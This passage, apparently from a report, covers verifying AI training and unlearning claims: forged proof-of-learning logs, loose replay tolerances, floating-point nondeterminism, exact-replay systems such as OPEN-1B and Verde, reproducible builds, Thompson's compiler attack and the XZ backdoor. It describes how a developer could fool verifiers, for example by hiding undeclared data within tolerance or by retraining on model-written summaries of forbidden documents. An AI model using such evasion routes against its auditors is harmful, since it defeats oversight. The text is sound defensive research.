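It is still unknown whether a thief who knows the final weights can find a valid training path to them with less computation than honest training. In a convex problem, where the loss has a single lowest point, anyone who trains for long enough arrives at the same weights, but the loss of a deep network has many low points. Fang and colleagues tried several methods, and all of them failed. From a different random start, no single training image produced an update that moved the weights closer to the stolen ones. A manipulated optimizer did bring them closer,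 but they were still far away after as much computation as honest training takes.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning robust, and that a proof would require a better understanding of optimization. Their conclusion applies to verification that tolerates noise and checks a sample. If replays matched the record bit for bit, the verifier would need no model of the noise. Fang and colleagues suggest relying more on cryptography, for example by requiring developers to commit to all their data before submitting the log.

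### Judging a log by the data it implies

Defenses against known attacks may not stop new ones, so Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, try to cover whole classes of forgery. They sort forgeries by whether the forger fakes the training algorithm or the data, and by whether the forger invents the checkpoints before or after choosing the algorithm and data. In the tiny-learning-rate attack, the forger invents the checkpoints first and then fakes the algorithm.

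They assume that the forger cannot reach the stolen weights by a training method that takes less computation unless that method uses those weights, and cannot find data that yield a chosen update with less computation than it takes to compute an update. From these assumptions, they prove that the checkpoints of an honest run contain more information about the training data than those of a run with a faked algorithm. If a forger's checkpoints move toward the stolen weights regardless of the data, they contain little information about the data.

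Measuring that information directly in hundreds of thousands of weights is impractical, so the verifier instead constructs a small set of artificial images that would reproduce the recorded path if a network trained on them. It then trains new networks on these images and measures how accurately they classify real ones. When two parties claim the same model, the verifier believes the one whose log leads to the higher accuracy, and it never needs to see the training data.

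Chang and colleagues tested this with three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, against seven forged logs for each. With the largest artificial sets, of 500 and 1,000 images, the honest log's accuracy was always higher, at 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With only 100 images, the ratio for the smallest network on CIFAR-10 was 0.54, so the verifier would have chosen a forged log over the honest one.

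In five of the six settings, the hardest forgery to detect came from a thief who trained normally but added a loss term that pulls the weights towards the stolen ones. The original paper had dismissed this method, but Chang and colleagues assume that the developer hands over an executable program, in which a verifier could not easily find the extra term.

They also broke an earlier scheme that checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints instead of replaying training. When the checkpoints were five epochs apart, an honest log and a forged one matched on five of the properties. The sixth, the largest jump between checkpoints, should have been smaller for the honest log, but it was 0.021 for the honest log and 0.019 for the forged one.

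This work gives designers of ownership checks explicit assumptions to test, which earlier schemes lacked. It helps much less with unlearning, because the method picks the better of two competing logs, while the publisher faces one developer and has no threshold for accepting a single log. A run that secretly included the publisher's documents would also leave checkpoints containing a lot of information about real data. Chang and colleagues note that most methods for constructing the artificial data work on images, and that verifying large language models could require a great deal of computation because of their size.

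### When the developer really trained the model

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that checking a developer's account of its own training run appears to be "strictly harder" than proof-of-learning, because the developer has the true log and may accept extra computation. The failed attempts to find a valid path with little compute are therefore weak evidence that a developer would fail too, because they assumed a model thief who lacked the original starting weights or data order.

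A loose constant tolerance is the most damaging of the failures. It would let the developer keep the old model, which learned the publisher's documents, and submit the log of a retraining that never happened. Zhang and colleagues came close to demonstrating this. They split CIFAR-10 into two disjoint sets, trained a model on one, and built a passing log for it from the other. With the tiny learning rate, the developer could list any data in the log. A relative tolerance stops both methods, so the verifier should treat it as a minimum requirement.

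A false log is harder to catch when it stays close to the true run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* reports a test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The experimenters secretly added data to one segment, either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent of computer code. Replaying the segment exposed both additions, and an unusually large change in the weights showed which segment to replay.

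Five percent of a segment was about 25 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Five thousand documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up only one percent of a segment, and a developer could leave out some of the declared text so that the weights changed by the normal amount. The paper acknowledges that its checks would miss a modest addition to a few segments and "cannot yet detect copyright violations", which is close to the publisher's complaint.

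Predictable selection is also a serious weakness here, because the developer knows which segments contain the documents. Xia and colleagues remove this advantage by choosing the steps only after the developer has committed to the log.

The GPT-2 paper also proposes a defence against rewriting the data list afterwards. The developer must compute the random seed from the hashes of all the training data, and the seed fixes both the starting weights and the data order. Deleting one document from the list changes the seed, so the old checkpoints no longer match it. The defence wouldn't expose documents that the developer left off the list from the beginning, and it wouldn't stop a developer from replacing data if the verifier failed to check the seed.

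Nguyen and colleagues note that their protocol, as described, does not require the segments to form one continuous run. The verifier therefore has to compare hashes to check that each segment ends where the next begins, in addition to matching the last checkpoint to the delivered model.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, design their system for a malicious trainer and consider attacks that include falsely claiming a sample was withheld. The system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, replays occasional updates, and treats any departure from the declared computation as invalid. On a model with two billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. The verifier needs access to both the model and the training data to check that a sample was left out. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot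 alter or imitate the obfuscated program that signs the records, even though it runs on the developer's own machines.

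## Why honest replays differ and how to make them match exactly

The verifier needs a tolerance δ because honest replays differ from the record, and a forger can hide small false steps within that tolerance. If honest replays matched the record bit for bit, the verifier could set δ to zero and compare hashes instead of measuring distances. Most of the mismatch comes from the way computers round numbers. Engineers know the causes and can remove them, but doing so slows training or requires more storage.

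### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Few results fit this format exactly, so nearly every operation ends with rounding. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a common 16-bit format, with a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

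a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds the sum to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning the result can depend on how the additions are grouped.

Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and every entry in a matrix product is a long sum. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, split each sum among many threads that run at once. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that GPU models differ in their number of computing units and the size of their memory caches. The software therefore divides the same product differently on each GPU model, which changes the order of addition.

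Nvidia's GPUs also differ in the circuits of their Tensor Cores, the units that multiply small blocks of matrices. Badash and colleagues found that the Ampere generation adds the running total to the first eight products of a block and then adds the other eight, while the later Hopper generation adds all sixteen at once. They also multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on an A100 and an L40S, and got 0.0020 on the A100 and 0 on the L40S. They don't explain that difference, and they report that the L40S's generation adds in the same pattern as the A100's.

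These errors are tiny, but they grow because each training step starts from the slightly altered weights of the one before. They can also matter in a finished model. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, a 2026 study of the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 on three kinds of processor, found that the model's top prediction can differ between processors even when the seed is the same.

### Other causes of mismatch

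Two runs on the same machine can differ because of auto-tuning. Several small GPU programs, called kernels, can usually perform the same operation, and the training software may time them and pick the fastest. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used training framework PyTorch, warns that noise in the timings can lead to a different choice on the next run. Some kernels also give results that vary from run to run. In one common implementation of attention, the operation that lets a language model relate words to each other, threads add their parts of the gradient to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

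Processors can compute a × b + c as one fused operation that rounds once, or as a multiplication and an addition that each round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. With separate operations, the computer rounds the product to 1.51 and gets 0, while a fused operation gives 0.0029. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model built so that anyone could replay its training exactly, notes that compilers make this choice differently on different hardware. Division causes a similar problem, because an ordinary processor divides and rounds correctly, but an Nvidia GPU may multiply by a rounded reciprocal instead.

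Processors also differ in how they handle subnormal numbers, which are very close to zero. These numbers have fewer significant digits than others and are slow to compute with. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, whereas CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default.

Replays differ much more when they use different random numbers, such as those that set the initial weights. Each platform has its own generator, so the same seed produces different numbers on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU and a CPU. On an Nvidia GPU, the numbers can also depend on how the software divides the work among threads.

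The remaining causes arise when a developer trains on many GPUs. A conventional data loader divides the documents among the GPUs, so changing the number of GPUs changes which documents share a minibatch. The communication software then adds up the GPUs' gradients in an order that depends on the size and layout of the cluster. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on a single device, the result agreed with that of Nvidia's communication library to about one part in a hundred billion, but the bits differed.

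### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives identical bits on different hardware. The deterministic mode in most training frameworks guarantees only determinism. PyTorch does not guarantee complete reproducibility across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds.

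Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the difference on the small digit-reading network LeNet. They replayed single training steps on two GPU models, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100, and recorded the largest distance between the replayed and original weights:

| | Replay on the same GPU | Replay on the other GPU |
|---|---|---|
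| Auto-tuning on | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Auto-tuning off | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Turning off auto-tuning removed the error on the same GPU but raised it tenfold on the other. Lower precision increased the errors further. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, the largest error across three networks was about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

Baluta and colleagues argue that a verifier with the original seeds, software and hardware should accept no error in the replay, since any difference would indicate cheating. Suliman and colleagues agree that zero error is achievable under those conditions but reply that verifiers often lack the original hardware. A verifier that calibrates the tolerance on its own RTX 4090 would set it at about 10⁻⁸ and then reject an honest developer who trained on a V100.

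Unlearning makes the hardware problem worse, because a publisher may demand removal years after the original run. Someone would have to keep the same GPU model and software release available for as long as the transcript might be needed. Otherwise, the developer or the verifier must handle differences between machines.

### Sharing the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues have the developer train at a higher precision than the final model needs, for example with 64-bit numbers for a 32-bit model, and round after each layer. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails to remove them when two GPUs compute values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

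Suppose the final format held only whole numbers. The developer's GPU computes 2.4999 and rounds it to 2, while the verifier's computes 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the developer records "down" in a log, and the verifier also rounds down and gets 2. But copying the direction can fail when a value is close to a whole number. If the developer computes 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, while the verifier computes 2.9999, copying "down" would give the verifier 2. The developer therefore records a direction only for values far enough from a number the format can represent, and marks the rest "ignore".

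With these logs, every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs (an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti) produced identical weights. Srivastava and colleagues tested two tasks: training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from a random start, and fine-tuning a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Runs that used rounding without the logs still diverged. In an unoptimized version of the software, the developer's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the verifier's replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

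Storage is the larger overhead. After compression, each training step added about 96 megabytes of log for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. A hundred epochs of the ResNet-50 run, at about 780 steps each, would fill roughly 7.5 terabytes. The verifier needs only 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. Each step's log for GPT-2 is reportedly 140 times smaller than a copy of the weights. That comparison uses 2.78 gigabytes for the weights, although 117 million weights at four bytes each take up only 0.47 gigabytes. For ResNet-50, each step's log is about as large as the weights.

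The logs also give the developer a little freedom. A developer who knows which GPU the verifier uses could find the values that the two machines would round differently and choose the rounding direction for each. With n such values, it can choose among 2ⁿ possible models. All of these models come from the declared data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues argue that a developer couldn't use this freedom to insert an arbitrary backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to future work. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that hardware errors aren't guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

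### Imitating the developer's GPU

In *Hawkeye*, the verifier finds out which GPU the developer used and imitates its arithmetic on a CPU, so the developer's training doesn't have to change. Nvidia doesn't publish all the details of that arithmetic, so Badash and colleagues worked them out by giving the Tensor Cores carefully chosen inputs.

To find out how many digits the hardware keeps during a sum, for instance, they had it add 1, −1 and a very small number, 2⁻ᶜ. The exact answer is always 2⁻ᶜ, but the hardware loses the small number if it lies below the last digit kept alongside the 1. The smallest number an Ampere GPU kept was 2⁻²⁴. Similar tests revealed the order in which the hardware adds numbers, how it treats subnormal numbers, and that it cuts off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

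A simulator that followed these rules matched the GPU exactly on all 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices. It also reproduced products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, taking 41 to 53 seconds for each on an Apple M4 Pro. An H100 running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly its peak rate, would take about 0.14 milliseconds for each, so the simulation is about 350,000 times slower. Badash and colleagues reply that an auditor has to reproduce a computation only once. That argument is reasonable for a few disputed products, but not for a training run.

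*Hawkeye* does not yet apply its simulator to a whole model. Attention, other operations and hardware from makers other than Nvidia would need more reverse engineering. For now, the simulator could settle a dispute about a single matrix product from a run on ordinary Nvidia hardware, if the parties could first narrow their disagreement to that product.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* does this narrowing. A client gives the same training job to two parties, who may not trust each other. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power decides between them. In an unlearning case, the two parties could be the developer and an auditor who repeats the whole run, and the referee could be a court or regulator.

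Honest parties must get identical bits, or they would dispute results for no reason. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operations that add numbers in the same order on all supported hardware. For a matrix product, the GPU adds up the products within each entry one after another, but it can still compute many entries in parallel because each entry is a separate sum.

Suppose that two parties have each trained for 80,000 steps and disagree about the final model. The referee proceeds as follows:

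1. Each party sends the hash of its final checkpoint. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. Each party sends the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee looks for the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to a segment of 4,000 steps.
3. Both parties rerun that segment and send 20 hashes from within it. Repeating this narrows the dispute to 200 steps, then 10, then a single step.
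4. For that step, each party sends a list of hashes, one for every operation in order. Each hash covers the type of operation, its inputs and its outputs. The referee checks that the list produces the Merkle root that the party already sent as its checkpoint hash, so neither party can change its story.
5. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ and asks both parties for the details.

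If the parties name different operations, the referee consults the agreed design of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation, both of which the parties have already agreed on. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee carries out that operation itself. This takes about a hundredth of the computation and data transfer that rerunning the whole step would. With 20 checkpoints per round, the parties rerun less than 6 percent of the training.

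The procedure always identifies the correct result if at least one party is honest. If the developer and the auditor agree on a false result, nobody starts a dispute, so the referee never checks it. The auditor also has to repeat the entire run, which at least doubles the total computation.

RepOps also slows training. Training a Llama model with one billion weights took 67 percent longer with RepOps than with PyTorch's usual operations on an A100, and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning resembles approximate unlearning more closely, and it took 126 percent longer for a Llama model with eight billion weights. All these tests used 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, while developers usually train large language models at lower precision on many GPUs.

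### A language model trained for exact replay

OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, extends this approach to a cluster. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of training. Gensyn published the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program that can replay any step on an Nvidia GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer. Each checkpoint holds a 16-bit weight and two 32-bit optimizer moments per parameter, so it takes about 16 gigabytes, and the whole set takes about 13 terabytes.

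RepOps also handles the other causes of mismatch. It never fuses multiplication and addition, and it replaces subnormal numbers with zero on all hardware because Apple's GPUs do so anyway. Its random-number generator calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so dividing the work differently doesn't change the numbers.

The order of the training data doesn't depend on the cluster either. The seed and the list of data files determine a single sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long, and every step uses a fixed stretch of that sequence. The step still uses the same windows when GPUs are added, although different GPUs may process them.

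At every step, the cluster also computed hashes of its training data, weights, optimizer state and gradients. An auditor with one device can reproduce a step from the main part of the run in this way:

1. The auditor loads the state before the step and finds the right place in the data sequence.
2. The device does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another. For each, it computes the gradients of the six small batches that the GPU handled and averages them.
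3. It adds the results of the eight GPUs in each machine in a fixed order.
4. It adds the totals of the six machines in the same pairs as the cluster did: one and two, three and four, five and six. It then joins the first two sums and adds the third.
5. It applies the optimizer, hashes the new state and compares the result with the published hash.

With 100 steps between checkpoints, an auditor may have to replay up to 99 earlier steps to reach the one in question. At the speed of one H100 in Gensyn's single-machine test, a step would take about 15 minutes, 100 steps about a day, and the whole run nearly two and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to certify different steps. They write that the run produces a single hash that "definitively proves" the training went as declared, but the hash only commits Gensyn to one account of the run, and people must replay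 the steps to check that account.

The run gave some evidence that exact replay works. It stopped several times and restarted from earlier checkpoints, and Gensyn used the hashes of the repeated steps to check each restart.

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model, without hashing in either case. Their software had much lower utilization, which is the share of the GPUs' peak computing rate that went into training the model.

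| | PyTorch | OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one machine | 288,000 | 42,100 |
| Tokens per second, six machines | 1,136,000 | 217,500 |
| Utilization, one machine | 40.5% | 5.9% |
| Utilization, six machines | 26.6% | 5.1% |

OPEN-1B's software was thus 6.8 times slower on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. Hashing added about six seconds per step, or 21 percent of the running time on six machines, which made the software 6.7 times slower there. At PyTorch's measured speed, the same cluster would have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

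These slowdowns are much larger than the 67 percent in the *Verde* tests, partly because PyTorch was using fast 16-bit arithmetic here. With 16-bit numbers, Gensyn's own operations were 12 times slower than PyTorch's on one machine. To recover some of the speed, Gensyn did most of the multiplication with 8-bit integers, but the resulting model was somewhat worse, with a loss at the end of training about 0.2 higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version.

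Another advantage of integers is that adding them involves no rounding as long as the total fits in the format. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that runs trained models entirely on integers. A language model run on this system gave identical output hashes on two types of processor. The system does not train models, which also requires computing gradients and updating the weights.

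### What a tolerance of zero rules out

With a tolerance of zero, a forger can no longer pass off the mismatch between invented checkpoints and their replay as honest noise, however small the steps between them. The check also becomes much more sensitive to undeclared data. In the GPT-2 test described earlier, the hidden data made up at least 5 percent of a segment. In an exact replay, a single undeclared document would cause a mismatch at the step that used it, unless the recorded state was identical, bit for bit, to what it would have been without the document, in which case the model learned nothing from it at that step.

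Exact replay also makes data forging harder. Suliman and colleagues tested existing methods for replacing a minibatch with another that gives nearly the same update. When they replaced all the examples in a minibatch, the errors in 32-bit training were at least 10,000 times larger than those of honest replays. When they replaced only one example in a hundred and trained in bfloat16, some errors were no larger than the honest ones, so a verifier with a tolerance loose enough to accept honest replays would have missed them. Exact replay would expose these replacements because their updates only approximate the original.

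A developer could still look for a minibatch that gives exactly the same update, as in the earlier example with one weight. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many such minibatches may exist if the examples can contain any real numbers. But images and labels can take only certain values, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid replacement may be computationally infeasible. They have not proved this, and their analysis covers simple fully connected networks, not language models.

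Exact replay does not verify steps that nobody replays, or reveal copies of the forbidden text in the declared data. OPEN-1B's training data includes two large web collections, and Gensyn did not remove near-duplicates that appear in both. If a publisher had its documents deleted from one collection, versions of them could remain in the other, and a retraining run on the remaining data would still match its record exactly. Matching hashes also would not show that an approximate unlearning run had removed anything, since an ineffective procedure can be replayed exactly too.

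An exact replay can also reproduce a programming error. In an early version of OPEN-1B's software, the 8-bit attention code produced gradients of zero for one part of the network. An auditor who replayed a run with that code would have obtained the same zeros and matching hashes.

The auditor's result therefore depends on the quality of RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. Gensyn owns the library, employs all nine people who wrote the OPEN-1B report, and has a commercial interest in this kind of checking. When it began selling a digital token for its computing network in December 2025, it advertised "deterministic verification" as a feature. An auditor who didn't want to rely on Gensyn would need to inspect the library's source code and build it independently, or write another library that produces the same results bit for bit.

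## What reproducible software builds show about verifying a model's origin

An auditor who inspects the source code of RepOps still has to check that the library Gensyn ran was built from that source. Nearly all software has this problem. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that a computer runs. Most people download the binary even when the source is public. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, points out that nobody really knows whether the binary matches the source, not even the people who built it. An attacker who broke into the machine that compiles the code could add malicious code that isn't in the source.

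Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the output files bit for bit. A rebuilder compiles the published source in the declared environment and compares the result's hash with the distributed file's. If several independent rebuilders get a match, an attacker would have had to compromise all their machines in the same way to hide tampering with the compilation.

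### Removing the causes of mismatch

Most mismatches between builds have simpler causes than the rounding differences in training. Levsen's slide of common causes lists "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice, and "all the rest" once. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) describes several other causes, any one of which can make the whole build differ.

| Cause | How it changes the file | Usual fix |
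|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into the file | Use the date of the last change to the source |
| File order | Different machines list the same files in different orders | Sort the list first |
| Paths | A build in /home/alice/project embeds that location | Remove the path, or build in the same location |
| Locale | Language and regional settings change how text is encoded | Set one locale for all builds |
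| Parallel work | Tasks finish in a different order each time | Write the results in a fixed order |

The developers of the programming language Go changed its compiler and related tools to remove ten causes of variation between builds. Since August 2023, these tools have produced identical output whatever the operating system, processor type or time of the build.

Debian, a free operating system with more than 37,000 source packages, measures reproducibility with two tests. The older one builds packages under deliberately varied conditions to provoke mismatches. In mid-2026, Reproducible Builds counted 36,485 packages (95.4 percent) that passed this test on ordinary PC processors, and 1,256 (3.3 percent) that compiled but did not match. The newer test recreates the original build environment and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen reported a success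 rate of 97.2 percent for PC binaries and 98.3 percent for packages that run on any processor. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, argues that the newer test matters more to users because it covers the binaries they run. Also in May 2026, Debian's release team began blocking new packages that were not reproducible and existing ones that had stopped being reproducible, though it allows exceptions.

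Python packages, which include much of the software for training models, do far worse. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes a study by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases. Only 15.4 percent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 percent of another's matched the published packages byte for byte. Counting only rebuilds from equivalent source, a program that ignores harmless differences found 60.2 and 78.9 percent equivalent. It can ignore a changed timestamp, for example, because timestamps usually don't affect what software does. A verifier could ignore few details in a file of weights, because almost every number in it can affect the model's output.

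Software can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report describes how Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. Of these, 83 percent still compiled, and 94 percent of those matched, so about 78 percent passed. Most of the apps that no longer compiled depended on software that had disappeared. A developer who wants a training run to stay replayable would therefore have to archive the compilers, drivers and libraries along with the checkpoints.

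### Signed build records and public logs

Someone rebuilding a package needs to know exactly what the original build environment contained. Debian's build machines therefore produce a .buildinfo file for each package, which lists the hashes of the output and the version of every package the build relied on. A digital signature on this file shows who issued it and reveals later changes. But a compromised build machine can sign a false record, and the only way to test the record is to rebuild the package.

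Signatures also don't stop a company from signing two versions of a program and giving a clean one to auditors and a malicious one to a chosen victim. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list of released files that the operator can only add to, usually structured as a Merkle tree. In the earlier example with four documents, the root was r = H(p, q). If the log gains four more entries, its new root is R = H(r, s), where s is the root of the four new ones. Anyone who kept r can ask the operator for s and check that H(r, s) equals R. If it does, the operator has not altered or removed any of the first four entries. When users' software refuses files that are missing from the log, an attacker has to list the malicious version publicly, where a rebuilder may notice that no published source produces it.

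*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that Sigstore, a service for signing software, keeps a log of this kind. Levsen still lists using transparency logs to compare rebuilders' results as future work for Debian.

A developer could log the hash of every training transcript and every released model to show that each existed by the date it was logged. The law seldom requires this. In a message that Reproducible Builds quotes, Colin Winter of Markovian Protocol observes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires certain logs but does not require that outsiders be able to check that they are unaltered. A regulator then has to trust the company it is auditing. Logging models would help customers who download the weights, since they can check the hash against the log, but customers of a hosted model receive only its answers and cannot tell whether the logged version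 produced them.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Rebuilders who all use the same compiler share its faults. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could exploit this:

1. Alter the source of the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
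2. Add a second alteration that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both alterations into the result.
3. Compile this source once and install the binary as the official compiler.
4. Delete both alterations from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler. Reading the source of either program doesn't reveal the compromise, and a rebuild with the official compiler matches bit for bit. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that an attacker could hide the same trick in other tools or in the processor's built-in code.

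Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that Henry Spencer outlined in 1998. It requires a second compiler, T, which can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the test. The suspect compiler has a binary, A, and published source code, s. A supposedly came from compiling s with an earlier copy of the same compiler.

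1. The tester compiles s with T, which gives a new compiler, X. Its bits differ from A's because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as A is supposed to.
2. The tester compiles s again, this time with X, which gives Y.
3. The tester compares Y with A bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, Y matches it, because two compilers that behave identically produce the same output from the same source. Thompson's compiler would fail this test because T does not insert the two alterations into X, so X cannot insert them into Y, and Y differs from A. Wheeler proved that if Y matches A, then A corresponds to its source, assuming that T compiles s correctly and that the tester can trust the equipment and the copies of the files.

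Wheeler tried the method on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and the comparison exposed extra code that dealt with a login program. A larger trial checked GCC, a widely used C compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. At first the files differed, although nobody had tampered with them. GCC's build procedure had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the final binary mixed the output of two compilers. After Wheeler corrected the procedure, the files matched exactly. A mismatch therefore shows that one of the assumptions has failed, but finding out which one can take a long time.

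### From binaries to weights

The parts of a software build correspond roughly to those of a training or unlearning run:

| Software build | Training or unlearning run |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, code and hyperparameters |
| Record of the build environment | Software versions, random seeds and data order in the transcript |
| Compiler | Training framework and GPU kernels |
| Binary | Weights |
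| Rebuilders who each compile the whole program | Auditors who each replay part of the run |

Donaghy and colleagues model their audit of OPEN-1B on the way users of open-source software each check a particular module or function. But software rebuilders usually repeat one another's work. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian, which also packages a tool that lets users require a minimum number of confirmations before installing a file. When auditors divide a training run among themselves, each segment may get only one check. If one auditor in twenty is careless or dishonest and segments are assigned at random, a false segment would get past a single auditor 5 percent of the time and past three independent auditors about 0.01 percent, but using three auditors triples the work.

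Finding enough auditors for training runs may be hard. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that users gain nothing from reproducible builds until independent verifiers repeat them and installers act on the results, and that very few verifiers exist. Most packages compile in minutes, so a volunteer can rebuild many and try again after each mismatch. Debian's contributors have fixed more than 4,300 reproducibility bugs. Training runs can last for months on thousands of processors, so nobody can repeat whole runs to find bugs this way, though checkpoints let auditors test one segment at a time.

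Thompson's argument also applies to training tools. Suppose a developer runs a filtering program to remove the publisher's documents from a data collection. The program's source code is correct, but its binary secretly keeps the documents. Every auditor who runs that binary on the original collection gets the same output, with matching hashes. An auditor could expose the trick by rebuilding the filter from source with a compiler that has passed Wheeler's test.

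Wheeler's test applies less directly to the training framework, because an ordinary framework's source code doesn't fix the order of every addition. Two frameworks without malicious code can therefore produce different weights from the same data. RepOps fixes the order, so an auditor can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU and expect identical bits. Malicious code in Nvidia's compiler would cause a mismatch unless Apple's compiler contained code with the same effect. This provides some of the diversity that Wheeler's method relies on, but both replays still use one company's library and would share any flaw in its design.

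Secrecy is another difficulty, because outsiders can rebuild a program only if its source code is public, and many model developers keep their training data private. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, suggests that trusted organizations could check proprietary software and publish only the hashes of the source and binary. Auditors could do the same for training data, and two auditors could use a published commitment to confirm that they had received the same files. This would still require trusting the auditors to search the data properly.

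### Harmful inputs and matching rebuilds

A matching rebuild shows that the binary came from the declared source, but that source may be malicious. In 2024, investigators found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a data-compression library that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used. The attacker had become a maintainer by winning the existing maintainer's trust. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) explains that the malicious code was in the public source, disguised as files for testing the library. Altered build scripts extracted it and linked it into the finished library, where it could give the attacker remote access to servers.

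A reproducible build from a compromised source archive "does not help", according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024). Anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from the official release archive in the same environment would have compiled the backdoor too. Comparing the archive with the project's public repository would have been more useful, because the script that started extracting the backdoor was only in the archive. A verifier could likewise compare a developer's data with the original public collections, where these exist, to find documents that the developer added.

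The XZ attacker hid the code in test files because reviewers rarely read them. Most training data gets no closer reading. OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens come to about 300 billion words, at a typical three-quarters of a word per token. At 250 words a minute, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 10,000 years to read them, and larger models train on trillions of tokens. Software can search the text, but an auditor has to know what to look for, and Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their audit establishes which data the model learned from, but an auditor would still have to work out what the model learned from that data, so their claim that the audit lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" is too strong.

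*Build Code is Still Code* proposes to stop attacks like the one on XZ by preventing the compiler from reading test files, which it has no reason to use. Training has no such boundary, since the model is supposed to learn from every document in its data. A developer could exploit this by using the old model to write detailed summaries of the publisher's documents, then adding them to the data for a retraining run. The run would replay exactly, and a search of the declared data for the documents' hashes would return no matches.

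## Random audits of committed runs and their odds of catching a deviation

A step is bad if its recorded result does not follow from the declared computation. Exact replay exposes a bad step only if someone replays that step. Replaying every step of a long run takes too much compute, so a verifier replays a sample and judges the rest by it. Whether the sample is a reliable guide depends on when the developer learns which steps are in it and on how many steps are bad.

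### Commit, seal, draw, replay

If the developer knew the sample before training, it could compute those steps honestly and invent the others. If it learned the sample afterwards but had committed to nothing, it could repair the chosen steps before handing them over. Xia and colleagues prevent both with a fixed order of events:

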